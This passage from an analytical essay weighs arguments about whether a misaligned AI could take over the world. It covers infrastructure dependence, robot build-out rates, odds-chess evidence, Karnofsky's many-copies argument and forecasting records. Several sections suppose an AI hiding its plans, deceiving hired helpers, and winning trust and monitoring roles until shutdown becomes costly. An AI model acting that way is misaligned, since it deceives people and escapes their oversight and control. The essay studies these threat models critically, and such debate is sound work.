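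Bletchley Park also gives some support to the other side, because it shows that thousands of people can contribute to a project without understanding it. Most workers there knew only their own part, and many did not learn what the operation had achieved until decades later. But they knew that they were working for their own government in a war, and the law punished anyone who talked. An AI would need the same discretion from contractors who could go to the police at any time.

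Lee adds that AI systems need many people. Meta credited 736 people with its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, up from around 170 for Llama 2. AI has since taken over much of the programming, but it still runs on equipment that people install, cool and repair. A chip factory needs machines, pure chemicals and spare parts from hundreds of suppliers, and each supplier has suppliers of its own.

A sudden strike would be dangerous for the AI because it depends on infrastructure that people keep running. If a pandemic killed enough people, RAND's team wrote, that infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable. A cyberattack that brought down the electricity grid would have a similar effect, since data centres have only limited backup power. The AI could keep a few computers running on solar panels and stored parts, perhaps for years, but they would run very few copies of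 it, and it would have lost much of the computing power that gave it an advantage.

The objection is strong against a plan to kill everyone soon, but weaker against a plan to rule. An AI that wanted to stay in power could leave the workers alive and make them keep the electricity running, as conquerors usually do. It would then depend on people who hated it and knew how to cut the power. Like an occupying army, it would need guards to deal with sabotage, whether human or machine.

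### How quickly could machines replace the workers?

An AI with enough robots would not need anyone's cooperation. Roboticists tend to doubt that this could happen soon. The last mistake on Rodney Brooks's 2017 list of mistakes about AI was overestimating the speed of deployment. He pointed out that people in computing get used to rapid change because a company can send new software to millions of users for almost nothing. Physical equipment costs money to build, and its owners keep it for as long as it works. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s. Brooks expected robots to spread as slowly as other physical equipment.

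Much of that delay comes from owners who have no reason to hurry. An AI preparing a takeover would have a reason, and so would a government that believed it was in an arms race. The Second World War suggests what determined governments can do. American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average while the country rebuilt its industry for the purpose.

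If an AI began with a million capable robots and needed a billion to replace human workers in the essential industries, the number of robots would have to double ten times.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to go from a million to a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 10 months |

The wartime pace would take ten years. *AI 2027* allows a little over two years, which would require a doubling about every three months. Robots, unlike aircraft, could help to reach such a pace because they can build more robots and work through the night. But they would also need more mines, power stations and chip factories, and the slowest of these would limit the rest. The AI might manage with far fewer than a billion robots if it had no human population to feed, clothe and house. In that case it could strike earlier, but it would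 still need enough machines to make every part of its own chips.

### The price of a feasible strike

Critics object that an AI would depend on people to act in the physical world. Proponents can reply that it could hire people, deceive them or wait until it has its own workforce. These replies make the strike more believable but less alarming, because much of the alarm came from the idea that it would happen before anyone could react.

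| How the AI acts on the world | What has to work | Warning people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecular machines | A technology that researchers have barely begun to develop | Almost none |
| Hired or deceived helpers | Secrecy, and a way to survive once human society breaks down | Weeks or months of unusual orders and payments |
| Its own factories and robots | Years of trust from companies and governments | Years of visible construction |

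Waiting exposes the AI to discovery. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone found out what it was planning, it would have a 95% chance of going undetected for one month but only a 29% chance of going undetected for two years. During those two years, rival companies would also release new models, governments might pass new laws, and the developer might replace the AI with a successor that had different goals.

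The monthly risk need not stay the same, though. It might fall as people came to trust the AI and gave it the job of monitoring other systems. The construction would be in full view, but people would see a booming industry that made its owners rich and its country stronger. Discovering the plan might not be enough to stop it. Once an AI was running the power grid, the ports and most of the factories, people would depend on it so much that turning it off would itself be a disaster.

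By that stage the strike would be fairly easy, and the objections about hands, workers and spare parts would no longer apply. The critics' best question about the patient version is why companies and governments would hand over so much without keeping a way to take it back. They would make that decision many times over several years, and could get advice from other developers' AI systems.

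## Must proponents say how the takeover would happen?

Critics have found problems with every proposed route to a decisive strike, from nanotechnology to hired helpers. Many proponents are largely untroubled by this because their case does not depend on any one route. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to chess against a far stronger player, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. Their argument is mechanism-agnostic, meaning that they predict who would win but not how. It applies only to the strike, since it assumes that a far more capable AI already exists.

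### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky explained the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, whichever of them was playing. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, because he believes Kasparov is the better player.

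His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the city.

Applied to a takeover, the argument runs:

1. The AI wants something that people would try to prevent.
2. It is far better than people at everything that matters in the conflict.
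3. A side with that much of an advantage nearly always wins.
4. People should therefore expect to lose, even if they cannot say how.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning in their 2025 book, where they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. We can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will end up. They think the AI's victory is likewise easy to predict, even though its method is hard to predict.

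Proponents have a good answer to critics who ask for the exact plan. Someone who could always predict Kasparov's moves would play as well as Kasparov, so our failure to foresee a superintelligence's plan is no evidence that it would lack one.

The argument's weak point is the third step. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw nothing strange in his examples, because a thermostat set to 20°C also produces a predictable temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. But the temperature also depends on the heater's strength, and a small heater will not keep a house at 20°C through a Siberian winter, however good its thermostat. The same commenter pointed out that we trust Kasparov to win because of his record against other masters. No AI has a record of taking over the world, and because an ordinary chess game begins with equal forces, it doesn't show how large a disadvantage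 in strength a superior mind can overcome.

### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster and thought it was pointless to discuss the details of a fight that the amateur was bound to lose. The blogger titotal tested this claim in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) using games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of the usual pieces.

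titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, on a scale where a master has about 2200. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won or drew about 50 games before titotal finally beat it.

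Against Stockfish without its queen, titotal tried to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. Players count a queen as nine points, so titotal began with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points against 18, a 50% advantage, and give Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. The reasoning that makes an AI's victory "obvious" would also have made it obvious that Stockfish could win without its queen.

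But Stockfish is a poor opponent for this test. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and against such an opponent every move loses when it is a queen down. It therefore does little to favor confusing positions over simple ones. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to play to a particular opponent's weaknesses. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but doesn't exploit the opponent either. If the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, random play wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. Playing paper every time wins half and loses only a quarter, although an opponent who noticed could win every round by playing scissors.

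In 2024, volunteers working on the open-source program Leela Chess Zero trained a version to exploit people in this way. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), they used games between Leela and a program that imitates strong human players. Starting without one of its knights, Leela then won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost 2. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of 21 games against grandmasters at the same odds and lost 10.

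The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the Leela bots at home. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. According to Kaufman, Nakamura expected to do better when Leela gave up a rook and was surprised to lose. The table adds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A draw counts as half a point.

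| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
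| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | About a minute | 50% |

Xiong won a $300 prize for his result. No other grandmaster or international master who tried that challenge at the same speed got even a level score.

These results seriously weaken titotal's main example. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) rates the queen-odds version between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the human has. titotal's rating on the same website was 1600 at the slower speeds. Even against an opponent rated 2000, the rating formula would give titotal about 9% of the points instead of 90%. The original experiment tested Stockfish, which plays much worse a queen down than a machine can.

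titotal's general conclusion survives, because the necessary handicap grew but did not disappear. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that collects results for larger handicaps, one commenter had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. That person beat Leela after some nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The post also suspects that casual games flatter Leela. People who keep winning get bored and stop, while people who keep losing want another try, and many copy Leela's fast play when they would do better to slow down.

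Time made a large difference. In fast games without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909, but in Jerusalem, where the humans had an hour and a half each, it performed like one rated 2321. Kaufman estimates that in a slow game, a player rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would need only an extra knight. This suggests that in a takeover, people's advantage in resources would be worth far more if they had months to respond rather than hours.

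Players needed great care to win even the slow games. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97% on the website's measure, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until the human made a serious error. People facing a hostile AI would presumably make many errors, and they would also have to agree on their moves.

Real conflict differs from chess in other ways, and these differences favour different sides. titotal says that hidden information, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent party. One of titotal's readers added that a hostile AI would hide the fight until it was sure of winning. The AI in *AI 2027* does something much like collecting extra pieces in secret before the game starts, which a chess player cannot do.

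People can do things that the rules of chess forbid, such as switching off the opponent's computer or asking another machine for advice. Any of the players in Jerusalem would almost certainly have won with an extra rook and Stockfish to suggest the moves. Leela's training also has no obvious counterpart in a takeover. It learned from a huge number of games against imitations of human players, which it could lose without consequence. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as persuasion or breaking into computers, but it could not rehearse the whole thing against real governments.

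Given the evidence from odds chess, the third step holds only up to some limit, and nobody knows where that limit is. The limit moved far within about two years under the same rules, which should worry critics. Anyone who had estimated a safe advantage from Stockfish's play would have set it much too low.

### "At least as good as nanotechnology"

A proponent can admit all this and still argue that an AI's abilities would be well past the limit. Yudkowsky did so in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI with some way to affect the world could easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example was nanotechnology built from mail-order proteins, which he had also given to Hanson.

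He called this a lower bound, meaning the least that such an AI could do. The reasoning is that a smarter mind could think of any plan a person can, and would use it unless it found a better one, so its best plan is at least as good as ours.

That argument holds only if our plan would work. Yudkowsky based his lower bound on detailed analyses of what nanotechnology could physically do. titotal began with this scenario, investigated the laboratory record, and found that researchers had barely started on the chemistry. Analyses of what physics permits leave out how long the work would take, so they don't establish a lower bound on what an AI could build in a few weeks.

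Some lower bounds on what an AI could do are firmer. People with money and an internet connection hire others every day, and we know that diseases can kill millions. But an AI limited to plans like these would be slower and easier to notice than one with nanotechnology, and it would still need people to keep its computers running.

Two replies on the forum LessWrong objected to this part of Yudkowsky's list. *Contra EY* criticizes him for showing little interest in how the AI would take over, although his post implies that the takeover would happen too quickly for people to stop. *One does not simply replace the humans* disputes that an AI could manage without human infrastructure. Neither reply can rule out a method that nobody has thought of. But Yudkowsky's claims about speed and independence both came from the example, and an unknown method might be slow and dependent on human infrastructure.

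### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research. He asks readers to imagine AIs with roughly human skills and "a population in the same ballpark as (or larger than) that of all humans". If they wanted to take control, he argues, we would have "a civilization-level problem".

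Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model can run many copies on the same chips. Karnofsky estimated that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If 300 million copies ran around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as about 1.3 billion people with full-time jobs.

Karnofsky's version avoids several of the critics' complaints. It doesn't assume that AI minds will be to us as we are to gorillas, or that intelligence can replace a workforce, because the workforce is the source of the danger. Large, organised groups of people have also taken power from others many times in history.

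The comparison with a human population has a weakness, because three hundred million copies of an AI would begin in a few buildings owned by someone else, who could cut the power, whereas a hostile country's people live on their own land and grow their own food. Karnofsky's answer is that the copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers where nobody could easily shut them down. That is plausible, but it is itself an account of how a takeover would happen, and it requires the same secrecy, equipment and helpers that critics of physical-strike scenarios ask about.

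### The motte and the bailey

Sceptical readers may notice that the claim has changed. It was first about an AI that kills everyone before they can react, and it is now about a very large number of human-level workers who might become a serious problem. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel uses the term "motte and bailey" for arguments that move back and forth in this way.

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the term "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land protected only by a ditch, and the motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The defenders retreated to the motte when attackers came and returned to the bailey when the attackers gave up. A motte-and-bailey doctrine combines an exciting claim that is difficult to defend (the bailey) with a duller claim that is easy to defend (the motte).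 Its supporters fall back on the duller claim only under pressure.

Shackel was writing about postmodernist philosophers. One of his simplest examples, from the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, is the statement that morality is socially constructed. This sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" means only people's beliefs about right and wrong.

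The complaints in *Contra EY* point towards a similar charge against proponents of the fast takeover scenario. Their bold and modest claims look like this when set side by side:

| Subject | Bold claim | Modest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Method | *AGI Ruin*: an AI would gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure" | *AGI Ruin*: nanotechnology is the "concrete example I usually use" |
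| Attacker | *AGI Ruin*: a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" | Karnofsky: "something with human-like skills" in enormous numbers |
| Certainty | Yudkowsky and Soares: "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | Karnofsky: moving too fast "could mean catastrophe for everyone" |

Two of the rows compare claims made by different people, and proponents could fairly say that nobody has to answer for someone else's claims. Shackel accepted that one cannot accuse two people of a single fallacy, but he thought the criticism still applied if both declared their support for the same doctrine, since one of them could then advance the bold claim and rely on the other's modest one to defend it. Karnofsky does not fit that description, because he says openly that he is arguing for something different, and that it does not depend on superintelligence.

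A speaker can fairly restate a claim in less detail and keep the same conclusion, unless that conclusion depends on what they left out. In that case, the restatement is a retreat. The conclusion might be about how fast the takeover would be, how certain it is, or what governments should do.

Whether *AGI Ruin* must specify a method depends on which objection Yudkowsky is answering. If a critic doubts that an AI could win at all, he can fairly reply that nanotechnology is only an example, because other methods might work. If the critic asks why nobody would have time to react, the same reply gives up the explanation for the takeover's speed. Knowing that Kasparov will beat you does not tell you whether he will need 20 moves or 80. A proponent who no longer relies on nanotechnology therefore needs another reason to think the takeover would be fast.

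The 2025 book passes one part of the test more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story of an escaped AI is an illustration and that their argument depends little on its details. Their main recommendation, an international halt to the development of superintelligence, doesn't require certainty. A reader who put the risk of extinction at 10% might well support a halt, but would have to weigh that risk against the downsides of a halt.

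But proponents also claim that everyone will die, which requires the AI's advantage to outweigh any advantage people have in resources, at every stage from its first escape onwards. Odds chess shows that this is not guaranteed, since a weaker player with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one. Proponents never give up the strong claim, so they are not switching between two positions, but an argument without a mechanism cannot support so much confidence.

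Karnofsky avoids the motte-and-bailey mistake because he weakens his conclusion along with his assumptions. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes his conclusion as a claim about what AI could do if something directed it towards takeover. A proponent would make the mistake by citing Karnofsky to answer doubts about a week-old superintelligence, then still predicting an attack within weeks. Shackel calls the crudest form of this mistake "Motte, therefore Bailey".

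Some critics are open to the same motte-and-bailey charge. Newport's title calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he argues that nobody knows how to build one, which was also true of aeroplanes in 1890. The bailey is "it is magic", and the motte is "you have not shown that it would work". Shackel calls this diagnosis "invariably fatal", but a badly defended forecast can still come true.

### Ten routes at 5% each

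Another reason proponents give for not choosing a method is that a takeover could happen in many ways, and the AI needs only one of them to work. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

This explains why proponents react calmly when someone refutes a particular route. Removing one of the ten lowers the total only from 40% to 37%, so even proof that nanotechnology is impossible would hardly change the answer.

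The assumption that the routes are independent is weak, because they may all require the same thing, such as an AI that wants to take over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines the usual argument for catastrophe, which begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals. If that claim is false, every route is ruled out. Failing to meet the RAND team's requirements would also rule out every route, since an AI that could not survive without people would fail whichever weapon it chose.

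The table shows what happens when all ten routes share one premise. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but it can succeed only if the premise is true.

| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance that each route works if it is true | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

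If every route to takeover depends on a premise with only a 10% chance of being true, such as AIs having hostile goals, the total probability of takeover cannot exceed 10%, however many routes proponents list. An argument about that premise therefore matters more than an argument about any single route, and a critic who believes that AIs will not have hostile goals can ignore the list.

The routes also differ in speed. Suppose nine of the ten would take years and only nanotechnology would take weeks. Ruling out nanotechnology would still lower the overall chance of a takeover by just three percentage points, but it would eliminate the chance of one within weeks. Proponents who combine every route to reach 40% cannot use that figure as the chance of a sudden takeover.

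Critics who multiply the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle can make the same mistake in the other direction. Suppose an AI has to hide its plans, raise money, recruit helpers, build a weapon and keep its computers running, with a 50% chance of doing each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 3% chance of doing all five. But the tasks require many of the same abilities, so an AI good enough to do one would probably be good at the others. If it would either succeed at all five or fail at all five, its chance of success would be 50%.

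## Are failures of imagination or overhyped technologies the better precedent?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI takeover directly, so both sides also argue from the history of technology. Proponents cite experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it, while critics cite promised technologies that came late or never. Newport treats self-improving AI as a promise of this kind, which Silicon Valley futurists have repeated since the 1960s. These precedents bear on how much belief the scenario deserves before anyone looks at its details, so they matter for all three steps.

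### Experts who were wrong about flight

Proponents often mention Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer. Popular lists quote him as saying in 1902 that flight by machines heavier than air was "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". According to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, nobody has produced an original source for that line.

Newcomb did publish a sceptical article in October 1903, after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley failed at its launch. He suggested that flight might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had accepted they could not do. He also argued that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length, according to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*. A machine twice as long is therefore eight times as heavy but has only four times the wing area. Another of his worries, reprinted in Futility Closet's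 *Second Thoughts* (2024), was landing. He wrote that speed alone holds the machine up, so once the pilot stops, "he falls a dead mass".

Newcomb was less absolute than the popular story suggests. In the same article, he thought the twentieth century would quite likely see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He ruled out only a practical machine made from known materials, machinery and forces. That narrower claim was still wrong, because the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Newcomb repeated the argument in *Side-lights on Astronomy* in 1906, more than two years after their first flight.

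Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), called this kind of mistake a "failure of nerve", in which someone has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. He distinguished it from a "failure of imagination", in which someone reasons well from the known facts but forgets that vital facts may still be undiscovered.

Two other stories about flight are weaker evidence. A *New York Times* editorial said in October 1903 that a real flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* notes that it took 69 days. But the editorial was mockery, not an expert forecast. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord say that Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that the evidence is a 1908 speech in which Wright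 recalled a remark to his brother. He may have misremembered the remark, improved it for his audience, or made it in a moment of frustration.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Fermi's ten percent

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester. According to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". In the popular story, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

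Rutherford had reasons for his view. He was discussing reactions that physicists set off with a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares generating power that way to making antimatter in a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in the Ashburton Guardian, also presents his view as a conclusion from experiments. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon.

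If Rutherford meant what he said, his mistake fits Clarke's "failure of imagination". Chemists discovered only at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and that discovery made atomic power practical. Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrongly ruled out all others. Gwern, who writes about AI and statistics, makes the same point about flight. A critic could correctly have told the Wrights that their methods would never reproduce a bird's flight, but would have been wrong to say that people would never fly. Critics of the takeover scenario risk this error when they refute one route, such as nanotechnology, and conclude that no route exists.

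Rutherford's speech seems to have provoked Szilard's idea, though the timing of the idea is uncertain. Szilard found the confident dismissal so irritating that he looked for a way to prove it wrong. Aird thinks this makes the failed forecast less surprising. A reader replied, more convincingly, that it shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his own speech to start the search.

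Ord's other nuclear example is Enrico Fermi, who told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" but produced one within four years. When asked for a number, Fermi said ten percent. Events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so he may not have misjudged the odds. But calling the possibility remote misled people. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that a 10% chance is not remote if it means that we may die of it. A critic who calls the takeover scenario magic but privately gives it a 10% chance would mislead people in the same way.

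### Promises that came late or never

Critics have a list of their own.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| The physicist Homi Bhabha (1955): controlled fusion energy within two decades | In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered, but far less than the lasers consumed |
| Flying cars for ordinary drivers | American regulators approved one in 1956, and its inventor built about half a dozen |
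| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of AI (1958): a computer chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Simon (1965): machines able to do any work a person can do within twenty years | Nothing close to this existed in 1985 |
| Yudkowsky (about 1999): advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | By then researchers had barely begun on the chemistry |

Some of these stories also leave out relevant facts. People joke that fusion power is always thirty years away, but in 1976 American officials set out several timetables, each for a different level of funding. Congress then spent less than even the slowest one assumed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

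The failures had different causes, so they bear on the takeover scenario differently. The flying car worked, but few people wanted to pay for one. This example gives little comfort, because an AI planning a strike needs a weapon that works, whether or not anyone would buy it. Fusion is a closer precedent for nanotechnology, because physics permits it and decades of skilled work have still not made it practical. The chess forecast was wrong by about thirty years, but computers then went far beyond the best human players, so it supports the critics' doubts about timing and the proponents' view of the eventual outcome.

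Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made his guess about nanotechnology, and he has since disowned his writing from that period. The guess is still relevant because he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default, much as he now says AI will. That mistake weakens any appeal to his foresight, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

### Nobody counts the correct sceptics

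Both lists leave out the doubters who were right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle, doubling the cube, trisecting the angle or building a perpetual-motion machine. It was right about all four, long before anyone proved that the three geometry problems were impossible. Newcomb compared flight to the same three problems, and he is remembered for this because flight turned out to be possible, while people who correctly doubted perpetual-motion machines did not become famous for it.

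Aird suspects that Ord and Yudkowsky found their cases by looking for failures, or remembered the ones that suited their point. If experts had dismissed a thousand technologies and been right 99% of the time, they would still have been wrong about ten, enough for a list of famous mistakes. The list could look the same if they had been right only 1% of the time.

The critics' list has the same defect. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Evans notes that people dismissed aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers as toys, but that plenty of other things looked like useless toys and never became anything more. We can therefore predict very little about a technology's future from the fact that people laugh at it.

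Hand-picked cases can still establish a minimum for how often important technologies come as a surprise. If flight and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of such technologies surprised almost everyone. This refutes the claim that experts' dismissals are always safe to rely on, but it doesn't tell us how often those dismissals are wrong.

### Hit rates from larger samples

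A few researchers have scored whole collections of forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) assesses a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 predictions about the weapons of 2020, drawn from five works of the 1990s, including a novel.

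| Forecasts | Computing and information | Other technologies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for the year 2000 | About 80% | 50% or less in every field | Under 50% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | 87% | 65% | 76% |

The military scores are probably too high. The ten assessors were US Army scientists, they gave partial credit, and they made their judgments before 2020. Kott and Perconti also excluded predictions too vague to assess and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

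Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) got much lower figures with a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened near the predicted date, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

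Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology about as often as they underestimated it. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of mistake, and it favours neither side. But published forecasts are mostly about things that somebody expected to happen, so they don't show how often people were right to say that something never would.

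All three studies found that people forecast computing better than other technologies. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. If the same pattern holds for AI, proponents' predictions about what AI will do on a computer deserve more trust than their predictions about what it will build in the physical world. Even then, the 80% figure does not apply to an intelligence explosion, because that would break the trend.

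Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found studies like these hard to learn from. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and those who score well may have done so only because they chose easy questions. Many predictions are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, one prediction was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program, or anything else that existed in 2000, fits that description.

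People who mark their own forecasts also tend to give themselves high scores. According to a post on Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines's blog, he and some colleagues scored about 67%, and Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. The outside panel that judged Kahn and Wiener's forecasts counted fewer than half as successful.

### Choosing the reference class

Even with a perfect record of past forecasts, forecasters would still have to decide which ones resemble an AI takeover. They take a base rate from a set of past cases called a reference class, and an AI takeover belongs to many such classes.

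| Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Predictions that the world is about to end | Almost certainly false |
| Long-range forecasts about computing | Often right |
| Long-range forecasts about other technologies | Wrong at least as often as right |
| Past jumps in the rate of economic growth | Growth may speed up greatly, but many people share in it |
| More capable species meeting less capable ones | The less capable species often loses |

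Online debaters call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with a new one. Some classes are also biased. For example, every prediction of human extinction so far has been false, but nobody would be alive to record a true one.

Kokotajlo complained about this style of argument in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*. The "outside view" originally meant starting from the base rate of similar cases, which has good experimental support. He argued that people had begun to use the phrase for loose analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange ideas, which did not deserve the same authority. He advised people to drop the phrase and name their actual method. The advice applies to both sides, since pointing to Rutherford is an analogy and not a base rate.

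A close analogy is more useful than a loose one, but people often disagree about which analogy is close. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where the analogy people choose decides which policy they favor before they have discussed the war itself. Those who compare it to the Second World War will want to stop the aggressor early, while those who compare it to the First will fear escalation.

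Sometimes people can calculate the answer instead of relying on a precedent. The Idle Words talk opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has equations of that quality for an AI's growth or for a conflict with one, so people keep returning to precedents.

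### Who has been right about AI?

The debaters' own predictions about AI are a narrower reference class. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews about 700 pages of debate from 2008 to 2013 and assesses whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been less surprised by what followed. The table lists five of its verdicts.

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a vast hand-written database of facts, lead to powerful AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
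| Would AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought it likely |
| Would different AIs find it easy to share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements in one AI project help other projects? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |

Overall, the review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for him. The topics do differ in importance here. Yudkowsky was right about which research would lead to powerful AI, while Hanson was right about sharing and computing power, which help determine whether one project can leave the others behind. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. If AI had normally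 been built on such computers, a small team in a basement would have been a more plausible winner.

By contrast, the sceptics did badly at predicting the pace of progress. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

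| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

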